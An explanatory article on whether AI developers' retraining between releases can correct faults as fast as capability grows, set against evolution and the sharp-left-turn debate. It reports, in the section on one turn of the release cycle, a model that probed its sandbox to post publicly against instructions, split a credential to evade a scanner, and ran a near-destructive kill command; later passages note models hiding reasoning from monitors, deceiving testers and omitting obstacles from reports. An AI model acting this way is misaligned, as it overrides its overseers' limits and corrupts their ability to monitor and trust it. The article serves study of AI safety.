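# Retraining between AI model releases: can correction keep pace with capability?

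## Natural selection, training and the release cycle as three loops of correction

In retraining between releases, AI developers watch a model in use, look for faults in its behaviour, and change the model or build a new one before they release the next version. The models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights) that learn from text to answer questions, write code and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. OpenAI released six main models between December 2025 and November 2026, about ten weeks apart on average.

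AI safety researchers disagree about how much retraining between releases protects anyone. The disagreement tends to start from human evolution. Natural selection built humans slowly, and human abilities then changed far faster than selection could respond. Some researchers reply that AI developers, unlike evolution, can correct quickly and look ahead. Others think correction fails at a step nobody gets to repeat, or that it works only while capability grows slowly. Much depends on which process in AI they compare with natural selection, and there are at least two candidates.

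### What selection produced

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism passes on its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Over a very long time, it produced human brains with drives for food, sex and status. In the conditions human ancestors lived in, people who followed those drives tended to leave more descendants, without needing to know anything about genes.

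*A central AI alignment problem* (2022) draws a lesson for AI from this. Its author, Nate Soares, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an opinionated review of the debate, quotes him at length. Soares writes that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and that they cannot reason about genetic fitness. When humans gained that ability, he writes, they did not begin to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who took away good food and told them to calculate their fitness instead.

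The review adds that humans caused their own distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between the situations a system now meets and those of its training or testing. They did this by inventing things that were not available in the ancestral environment, such as ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Human skills survived the shift, because generating ideas, keeping the ones that work and building on them is as useful in biotechnology as in physics, but human drives no longer reliably led to reproduction.

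Selection has not stopped. If a heritable preference for large families exists, it is probably spreading now. But selection works slowly, and the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, fewer than three human generations ago.

Soares expects something similar from AI. At some point, he thinks, a system's abilities will leap forward and the good behaviour its training produced will fail to carry over. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more abstractly in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that reality exposes a learner's wrong beliefs, which the learner then fixes, but nothing exposes a goal that matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere. Yudkowsky expects this of outer optimisation in general, and his examples are natural selection and gradient descent, although they are very different processes.

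### Three outer loops

An outer loop is a process outside a learning system that observes what the system does and changes it in response. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI with a broad, human-like ability to learn), describes the usual parallel between natural selection and gradient descent. Natural selection changes the brain's algorithm through the genome. Gradient descent, a training method in machine learning, changes a network's weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the network's measured error.

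The essay then argues for a different match. The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run, and the adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained model. On this reading the engineers take the place of evolution, and they design things on purpose. (Quintin Pope's reply to Soares rests on a similar two-level reading of evolution.)

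The release cycle is also a loop, although it is easy to miss because people run it. In each turn, developers observe a model, diagnose its faults, change the data or the objectives, train, test and release. So a claim that AI "has a faster corrector than evolution had" could be about gradient descent or the release cycle, which have little in common except speed.

| Loop | Time per step | What changes | What information guides the change | Foresight |
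|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | One generation, roughly 25 years in humans | How common each gene variant is in a population | Which organisms left more copies of their genes | None |
| Gradient descent | Of the order of seconds in a large training run that lasts weeks | The network's weights | Measured error on the current batch of training examples | None in the step itself |
| Release cycle | Weeks to months | Data, objectives, instructions, monitors, sometimes the whole model | Incidents, users' conversations, test results, and the developers' theories about the cause | Some, as far as the developers understand the model |

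Foresight here means choosing a change for its expected effect in situations not yet met. Natural selection cannot do this. It keeps what worked, without any understanding of why, and the review of the sharp-left-turn debate notes that such a process suits only problems that allow an extraordinary amount of trial and error. Gradient descent cannot do this either. Each step lowers the error on the current examples, and good behaviour elsewhere depends on how the network happens to generalise. But a developer can think of a situation that no model has met, write a test for it, and train against any failure before the situation arises.

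The release cycle is much faster than human evolution. At ten weeks per cycle, about 130 cycles fit into one human generation. But AI correction has to keep pace with the growth of AI capability, which is a much harder standard.

The loops are also nested, which somewhat weakens the case for foresight. Developers choose examples and grading rules rather than writing good behaviour into the weights by hand. Gradient descent, which has no foresight, then runs again and finds weights that score well. A developer who wants a model to admit its mistakes has to find training that produces this, and the model may learn something that resembles it only on the training cases.

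### One turn of the release cycle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one turn of the loop in unusual detail. OpenAI had given a limited number of its staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods.

The correction began when OpenAI observed the model getting around its restrictions. OpenAI had asked it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment that blocks outside access), found one, and made the public submission. In another case, a scanner detected an access credential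 and blocked the model, so the model split the credential into fragments and reassembled it while the program ran. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour.

After several such incidents, OpenAI paused access and looked for causes. Earlier models had stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one kept trying. The safety controls checked each action separately, so a series of harmless-looking steps could add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

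In response to this diagnosis, OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and reports that the model then stayed within bounds over longer runs. It also built a monitor that reads the whole course of the model's work and can pause the session and alert the user, and it turned the observed failures into new tests.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is modest evidence because the set was small, OpenAI evaluated its own safeguards, and a model does not always repeat its actions when a situation is replayed. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out.

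The last step was a limited release, in which OpenAI restored some internal access and kept monitoring. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The whole cycle took place inside the company with few users, which is the easiest setting for one.

Public models go through the same steps on a larger scale. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, with the previous model on challenging requests drawn from real use and from people who tried to provoke bad answers. A week after the release, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Sometimes developers decide after testing not to release a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it fell short at "staying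 within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Kinds of repair

A developer can repair a fault in several ways, some much slower than others. The choice affects the correction lag, which is the time from a fault's first occurrence to the use of a model or safeguard that repairs it.

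A rollback is the quickest correction. The developer withdraws the faulty version and returns users to an earlier one, without any new training. The switch should take hours or days, but this is an estimate, because OpenAI lists the ability to "pause or roll back" among the things developers need without saying how long it takes. A rollback also restores the older model's faults, and it cannot undo what the newer one did. OpenAI quickly closed the speedrun submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it.

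New instructions are nearly as quick. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, two tests showed that the models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI added instructions in Codex, its programming tool, that reduce these omissions, and is still investigating the behaviour. The instructions don't change the models' weights, so the tendency presumably remains wherever the instructions are absent. A new monitor also works from outside the model, but building it, testing it on past incidents and reducing false alarms is more likely to take weeks.

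Post-training changes a model's weights by training an existing base model further to shape its behaviour. It is quicker and cheaper than training a new base model, and plausibly takes weeks to a couple of months, including tests. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared nearly two months after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI paused training for part of that time, and Bloomberg does not report how much of it was spent on training.

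A new base model takes months to produce. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which give a rough idea of the time. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the end of web crawling in May 2026, and the model was released on 3 September. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) puts it in August 2025, and that model was released on 11 December. Both gaps are between three and four and a half months, excluding any research and planning before the crawl ended. Some of GPT-6 Astra's other data is as recent as 6 August, four weeks before release. OpenAI does not specify what that data was, but its date suggests that a fault seen in July could, in principle, have influenced a model released in September.

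### The pace of releases

The table lists OpenAI's main models over eleven months, with day counts found by subtracting the dates. The dates come from OpenAI's list of releases, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and, for the last row, Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

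| Model | Release | Days since the previous main model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

These intervals go up and down between seven and twelve weeks and show no sign of shortening, although Axios wrote in April that AI releases were getting faster. The count depends on what qualifies as a main model. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Sol and Luna are cheaper models, and OpenAI trained them with methods similar to Astra's, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. If all of these count, releases look much more frequent in the autumn.

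A release need not be a full retraining, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it is. OpenAI declares in its EU summaries that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are not modifications or fine-tunes of a prior model. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra summaries also cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which implies that some later releases share their training data with an earlier model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5.2 had no new base model of its own, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's declaration. Perhaps the EU form uses "modification" more narrowly than engineers do.

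Models also change without any release. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that it continually updates its models, and that its comparison figures for older ones come from recent snapshots, which may score slightly differently from the originals. So a small fault can disappear between two named versions, while a fault in the base model might last through several. A new base model can also pick up habits from older models, because OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

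## The view that developers correct faster and with more foresight than evolution did

Soares calls the leap he expects in AI abilities a sharp left turn. The most detailed reply is *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) by Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in machine learning. Pope argues that the leap in human abilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks, and that nobody should use evolution to forecast AI at all. The essay won a first prize in a contest run that year by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Critics published long replies within days of the award.

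### Why human abilities leapt

Pope starts with an ordinary animal species. Each animal's brain takes a huge number of small learning steps over its life, and everything it learned is lost when it dies. Selection slightly changes the balance of traits in the species, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. So nearly all the learning happens within lifetimes.

Humans got around this with culture. Each generation passes on some of what it has learned, so the next one learns from better material. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. He thinks brains were already powerful learners and had been improving smoothly for a long time, but this did not matter much while each brain's knowledge died with it. When knowledge began to accumulate, human abilities rose far faster than selection could change genes, even though,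 on his account, brains had not suddenly become better at learning.

Pope roughly estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while selection makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns enters lasting culture, about 120,000 updates remain for each step of selection, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

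The one ten-thousandth is a guess, but culture would lose its lead only if the surviving share fell to about one part in a billion. The comparison of units is shakier. Pope counts one brain update as equal to one round of selection, which he thinks favors selection because a brain probably learns more from each update than selection does from each round. But a round of selection acts on thousands of genes across a whole population, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. The estimate supports "vastly faster" better than it supports any particular number.

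### Why Pope expects no repeat in AI training

AI developers could copy this arrangement. They could train millions of tiny models with slightly different designs, note which design did best, delete all the models and start again. Researchers have tried milder versions, such as neural architecture search, in which a program tests many network designs. But Pope points out that developers get more capability for their computing power by training a single large model. Gradient descent changes that model directly at every step, and the model keeps what it learned.

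Pope finds support in experiments with nested training. A method called model-agnostic meta-learning used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop than in its outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. OpenAI also reported that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final training run. If he is right, developers discard much less learning than they keep, and a new technique could not recover an enormous amount of wasted learning.

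Developers discard old models when they train a new base model from scratch, which looks a little like losing what a person has learned when they die. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before it. If the increase is tenfold each time, for example, all the earlier models together used about a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering that effort would help slightly, whereas culture gave humans access to learning that had been going to waste on a far larger scale.

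Pope writes that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to deliberately build an inner learning system with its own objective that makes no reference to human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process gets, and let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention. The human brain meets these conditions. It learns from rewards and its own prediction errors, neither of which refers to genetic fitness, and selection does not step in during a lifetime when someone learns habits that are bad for their genes. Pope compares such a developer to a car maker that fits "landmines as hubcaps". He thinks that if that company's cars explode, other car makers learn practically nothing about their own.

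He also rejects the lesson Soares takes from condoms. In the usual story, selection trained humans in the ancestral environment and they then misbehaved in the modern one, as a model might after release. Pope replies that a human brain learns throughout life, so a modern person is a new mind, built by the same learning process from different experience. On this view, the human case shows what happens when someone trains a fresh copy of a system on different data, rather than when a finished system meets a distribution shift.

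Pope thinks AI capability could still grow very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather new training data for themselves. The second possibility worries him more, because he expects a model's values to depend much more on its data than on its architecture, and he finds the long-term effects of training models on the output of earlier models hard to predict. But he considers the risk manageable, because training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations.

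### Objections to Pope's account

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, disputes the biology in Pope's argument. Genes were never the only thing passed from one generation to the next. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on microbes and hormonal signals, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit considers this a lot of machinery for copying behaviour. If other animals already had it, and the gains from passing on knowledge were as large as Pope thinks, he finds it suspicious that those gains were still available to humans.

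Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been culture. Once ideas could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, a second evolutionary search began, over ideas instead of genes, and it found fire, symbolic language and trade. He illustrates this with an imagined world in which an ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Animals could be well able to pass the string on and still never discover it. Progress in such a world comes in jumps, and nobody could forecast them by measuring how much parents can teach their children.

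One reader defended Pope by pointing out that speech is far more powerful than any channel other animals use to pass on what they learn, and that imitation copies an action without the reason for it. Pope's argument would then need only the weaker claim that other animals do not keep improving on what they inherit from earlier generations. This claim seems right, at least for nearly all species. But to set evolution aside completely, Pope also needs his claim that we understand why humans leapt ahead. Kulveit denies that we do, and his position is more convincing. We know that human knowledge accumulated, but not why this began when it did, or whether something comparable could begin among AI systems.

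Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disputes the inference. He argues that if civilisation had developed in small steps over millions of years, and people mostly cared about leaving descendants, everyone would have found human evolution reassuring about AI. If that history would have counted against a sharp left turn, the actual history must count for one at least a little. This is correct, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is, and Pope's account of the mechanism is a good reason to think it is weak.

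Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's conditions are stricter than they need to be. The inner system behaves the same whether or not a developer builds it on purpose, and it doesn't need a billionfold advantage over the outer process, only to be better at whatever matters. He also points out that selection has supervised culture. Religious movements that demanded celibacy, for example, limited their own size because their members had few children. This kind of check worked much better when cultures changed slowly than it does now that they change quickly within a lifetime. Kulveit likewise notes that evolution kept brains mostly in line with genetic fitness in every species except ours. So selection seems to have worked as a corrector until human culture changed too fast for it, and the same could happen to an AI developer even if Pope's conditions are never met.

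Pope's point about fresh training runs doesn't reassure Mowshowitz either. If what people want depends on the details of their upbringing and surroundings, then what a model wants presumably depends on the details of its training. Developers keep training more capable models on new data with new methods. Those are the conditions under which Pope says the same learning process produced different behaviour.

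Since 2023, developers have also begun training many models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, rewarding them when the final answer is right. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether this restores the two-level structure, with a long inner process followed by one outer adjustment. Another commenter replied that the comparison fails in two ways. Developers can train on the content of the reasoning as well as the result, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal thought or saw. A model also starts each chain with weights that already contain a good deal about human values.

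A chain of 100,000 words also contains about 12,000 times fewer steps than Pope's count for a human lifetime, and the model's weights don't change while it reasons. But the first part of the commenter's reply is weaker than it looks, because developers have a strong reason not to train on the reasoning. If they penalise reasoning that looks bad, a model can learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Many safety researchers therefore advise developers to reward only results, so that monitors can still rely on the written reasoning. A developer who follows this advice gives up one of its advantages over natural selection.

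Kulveit also objects that if you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new conversation, the model knows nothing about it. This is rather like Pope's picture of animals, because a model may work out useful things in millions of conversations, most of which are lost, and then the developer makes one change to the weights. The match is imperfect, since developers can save the conversations and train on them. But Mowshowitz, citing a comment by the researcher Steven Byrnes, notes that humans can learn by themselves, as can AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Language models in 2023 could not, though he expects that they will be able to at some point. If a future model could keep and share everything its copies learned, the change would be more like the arrival of culture than like anything in gradient descent.

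Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence is too strong. His narrower point holds up better: human abilities leapt partly because a powerful learning process had been losing almost everything it learned, and gradient descent on a single large model has no comparable loss. This is a good reason not to forecast that AI training will produce a leap of the same size or speed, though the reason is weaker for systems that learn a lot during use and then forget it.

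### From gradient descent to developers

Even if Pope is right on every point, his case does not show that developers can keep their models in line by watching and retraining them. Developers cannot learn from gradient descent that they are measuring the wrong kind of error. They find that out only in the release cycle, which is much slower. Pope removes one reason to expect a sudden leap, but developers could still miss a fault even if no leap occurs.

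Pope's essay comes closest to the release cycle when it compares alignment techniques with advances in capability. He lists eight techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. He considers them alongside eleven advances, such as better ways to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data, and expects no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. Settings that worked for an old architecture might not work for a new one, but he thinks ordinary engineering could fix this. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, because a new architecture is likely to have different internals.

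This is useful evidence that developers need not start again with every model. Pope suggests testing the idea by picking an alignment technique and a capability advance at random, combining them, and seeing whether the technique still works. But Mowshowitz objects that all the examples come from models of roughly similar ability. The pessimists predict that techniques will fail on much more capable systems, and success among similar models is weak evidence against that prediction.

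Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, compares developers with evolution in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence. MacAskill accepts evolution as a way to give a layperson the gist of training, and as a reminder that training for something does not guarantee it in new situations, but he thinks it is a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. He writes that evolution was not trying in any meaningful sense to make creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar environments, but "we will be doing the equivalent of that".

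He then lists things developers can do that evolution could not, such as watching a model in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to provoke bad behaviour. This is a real advantage. For example, no ancestral human met a contraceptive pill while selection was shaping human drives, but a developer can invent the equivalent of the pill and see how the model reacts. The advantage covers only situations that somebody thinks of and can simulate convincingly. When OpenAI designed its tests, it did not anticipate the model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox.

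Developers can also shape an individual mind in fine detail throughout training by adding examples aimed at a particular habit, whereas natural selection has to pick among whole organisms whose genomes vary at random. This is the point on MacAskill's list that Pope's argument supports most, and it's hard to dispute. It remains unclear whether the examples teach the habit the developers had in mind.

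MacAskill's next item is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which he says works only in limited ways. Pope is more doubtful about it as a route to alignment. He mentions a study in which researchers found the parts of a language model that copy a person's name to the right place in a sentence. When they switched those parts off, other parts that did not normally do this job took over. Pope values such findings for what they reveal about training, but this one also suggests that an unwanted goal would be hard to find and remove.

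Finally, developers can train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded intensely. But they also reward models for finishing long and difficult tasks, and a model that gets around obstacles finishes more of them. OpenAI's long-running model broke its restrictions while trying to finish a submission, which did not require a desire for power. MacAskill is right that nobody is trying to train ambition into these systems, but the commercial demand for persistence may produce some of the same behaviour.

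Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the list describes the whole development process, while the book used evolution to make a point about a single training run. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, is closer to MacAskill and thinks developers can learn a good deal before any attempt becomes critical. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum question about sudden jumps in AI, quotes a passage in which MacAskill describes a series of steps. Humans first try to align or control a system slightly below human-level general intelligence, then humans and that system together try to align the next one, and so on. He complains that the book skips this period, when AI could supply huge amounts of labour for alignment research. Each system must be trustworthy enough to help align the next, so an unnoticed error could pass from one system to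 the next.

MacAskill argues that the work developers do between one system and the next can lower the risk from AI substantially, and that the comparison with evolution hides this. He has still put the existential risk at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition, and he favours having ways to slow development down.

### Developers as breeders

Christiano suggests animal breeding as a better analogy than natural selection, because a breeder chooses deliberately. He thinks that breeding humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have produced friendly humans across the present range of human behaviour. He also finds it plausible that, if the smartest of the currently friendly humans kept running the process carefully, it would fail only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

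*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on how far natural selection can explain the development of AI, also uses domestication as a comparison. It accepts AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's warning that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies, on the condition that they "go feral" and compete and reproduce without human supervision. A forum post about *The Selfish Machine* explains why domestication fits within evolutionary theory. The biologist Richard Lewontin's criteria for natural selection require that some individuals reproduce more than others in a non-random way, but they don't specify the cause, which can be a hard winter or a farmer.

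The post quotes Darwin, who wrote that man selects for his own good but can act "only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. An AI developer is mostly in the breeder's position. The developer has purposes and can plan ahead, but judges a model chiefly by its visible behaviour. Two models that behave alike in every test will therefore get the same reward, whatever goes on inside them. Breeders seem to have produced dependable dogs this way, which is some evidence that selecting on behaviour can work. However, no breeder has had to worry that a dog understood the selection process and behaved well to pass.

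### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has built similar reasoning into its policy. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes "an iterative, empirical approach" in which the company tries to align highly capable systems and learns from what works and what fails. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) extends the idea to public releases and calls it iterative deployment.

OpenAI explains there that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden jump. A company that expects this can only practise for the jump, and should treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and so "deployment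 aids rather than opposes safety". Releasing models also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI drew the same lesson from its long-running model in July 2026, writing that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

The 2025 document is more cautious than this summary suggests. OpenAI warns against assuming "alignment by default" and calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It believes it can use more intelligent models to help align superintelligence, but concedes that this is "not yet proven". It also expects the risks of some future models may become unacceptable even given their benefits. For such models, it suggests testing in secure settings, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing what the AI produces instead of the AI itself.

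Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the document, and argued that it subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is a serious problem for a policy of learning from use, because evidence of a model's dangers comes largely from releasing it. A company that demands conclusive evidence before it holds a model back will tend to get that evidence too late. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, so it doesn't always demand that much evidence.

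The GPT-2 episode can support either side. OpenAI treats it as caution from a time when it expected a sudden jump. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks the company acted sensibly on what it knew. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, when nobody understood what would follow. Nothing much happened, but releasing in stages is meant to let a developer find this out while it can still switch the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses that option, because anyone can keep a copy.

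Mowshowitz currently supports iterative deployment, with proper precautions. He mainly objects to the assumption that progress will stay smooth enough for lessons to carry over. He counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible cases where something new suddenly became possible. He expects the important changes to come later, when greater ability could make safety methods fail and make their failure more dangerous at the same time. He concludes that iterative deployment is good only if a developer uses it partly to decide when to stop. He also thinks developers can be bolder with restricted releases than with open ones, because restricted releases leave them better options if something goes wrong.

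He adds that OpenAI's argument leaves out a drawback of releasing models. ChatGPT taught OpenAI a lot about how people use and misuse a chatbot, but Mowshowitz thinks its main effect was to greatly increase spending on AI and give OpenAI access to far more capital. A release that helps a developer correct its models can therefore also help pay for more capable ones, and it encourages competitors without teaching them what the developer learned.

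## The view that repeated correction fails at the one step that cannot be repeated

Brundage and Mowshowitz worry about what developers do with the lessons of each release. Other critics accept that developers can monitor their models, plan ahead and retrain every few weeks, but still expect correction to fail because the most important mistakes may stay hidden until nobody can fix them.

### A designer who looked ahead

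Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the algorithms of the human brain, agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons about it. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer called Ev, a demigod who can think ahead but doesn't know everything.

Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each person's inclusive genetic fitness to be about as high as it can be, given what everyone else is doing. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and innate drives to steer the learning. She makes injury painful so that people avoid it. To get them to eat sugary food, she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and makes sweet things rewarding, especially to the hungry. Then she tests groups of humans in the Africa of that time, watches how they do, and adjusts the design. Once she is satisfied,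 she leaves them alone and comes back in 2025.

Ev finds people who care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others dislike the drives she gave them and alter those drives, using Ozempic for hunger and Adderall for attention. She gave humans a taste for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, and some now satisfy it indoors with video games. According to Byrnes, television, social media and fentanyl all stimulate a drive more strongly and directly than anything in Ev's test environment.

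Evolution never made people want genetic fitness itself. If it had, Byrnes remarks, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. The lack of this desire began to matter only as people gained the power to reshape their surroundings.

Some writers think Ev should be pleased anyway, because humans haven't died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day colonise the universe. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional and that many different goals could have led her to the same design, so she might not mind if people someday replaced DNA with a sturdier molecule, or she might be horrified. He claims only that she would be surprised, and that AI developers might be too. This is a modest lesson, because most surprises are harmless and a designer who is present can respond to the others, whereas Ev was absent for 100,000 years.

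Byrnes attributes the size of the surprise to three abilities that work together. People generate and share ideas, select the ones that hold up, and accumulate them by building new ideas on those that worked. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data.

An AI can do the same where a program checks its answers. AlphaZero had a chess simulator that could recognise checkmate, and AI systems that write mathematical proofs can use Lean, software that checks formal proofs. Law, business and military strategy have no such checker. People make progress in these fields partly because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice. Byrnes thinks Pope's account of human culture explains how people pass ideas on but leaves out how they select and accumulate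 them.

Byrnes wrote this when OpenAI's o1 was new. He thought that public models had hardly any of the full combination, mainly because they forgot between conversations, as Kulveit had pointed out. He expected this to change, and his argument needs only that systems with the full combination arrive at some point.

When they do, they will find options that did not exist during testing. One reader answered that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes replied that language models had improved because people kept giving them more computing power, new data and better training. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. A steady record of upgrades by developers is therefore weak evidence about a system that improves through its own learning. Byrnes would bet that the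 transition takes longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he expects people to waste the time.

Ev tested her design and thought about it carefully, but she was still surprised. Byrnes supports testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, yet he has no idea what humanity will be like in the far future. A company would want an AI chief executive to handle problems nobody has foreseen, and it cannot test the AI on those.

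He thinks supervision during use makes a bigger difference. Developers can make spot checks, examine a model's internals as it works, and try to build models that accept correction. Ev did none of this while humans did whatever they wanted. With a release every ten weeks, a developer would have had about 520,000 chances to step in over the same period. The story is therefore a good argument against relying on tests before release, but a much weaker one against relying on continued monitoring and retraining.

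The AI researcher Beren Millidge, like Pope, gives a reason to expect such supervision to go well. People usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could apply them to things nobody can do yet, and ask when unsure.

Byrnes questions whether the AI's wish to follow those preferences would survive repeated rounds of new ideas, including ideas about itself. He also thinks people stay involved in AI's work today mainly because the models can't manage without them. Developers could try to give an AI an explicit goal, which Ev failed to do, but the goal would have to hold without further correction, and he knows of no historical precedent for that. He leans pessimistic, "although who knows".

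### How trial and error breaks down

Byrnes is concerned with AI that learns by itself. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks correction can break down well before AI can do that. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he starts from how engineers normally work. They try a design, see what goes wrong, and repeat until it works. Wentworth reasons that if people can fix AI this way, they will probably survive. He concludes that most of the danger lies in worlds where this process fails, and that safety researchers should concentrate on those.

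Two ways that repeated correction could fail were already well known. AI abilities might jump suddenly, so the first system after the jump would have to be right without any practice. Or a model might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth thinks other failures, which require neither a jump nor a scheming AI, are more robust.

Developers can hide problems from themselves. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others, so the dashboard looks better while customers get the same faults, or worse ones. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback does this too, because it rewards good answers along with bad answers whose faults the human judges tend to overlook. The remaining faults are harder to see and therefore harder to fix. This can happen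 with weak models as well as strong ones.

Organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century abilities. The reply is fair, but it means that hidden faults are fatal only if they cause a disaster that nobody survives to learn from. Otherwise people discover the fault late, after great harm, and then correct it.

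Developers may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread around the world. Nobody asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing it as a generator gave them no reason to.

Wentworth doubts that we could rely on an AI to suggest the right questions. He imagines a medieval lord whose enemy has discovered gunpowder. One AI tells the lord that the enemy's strange powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual for making it lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to judge between them. To check for himself, he would have to mix explosives in his yard by following instructions he doesn't understand.

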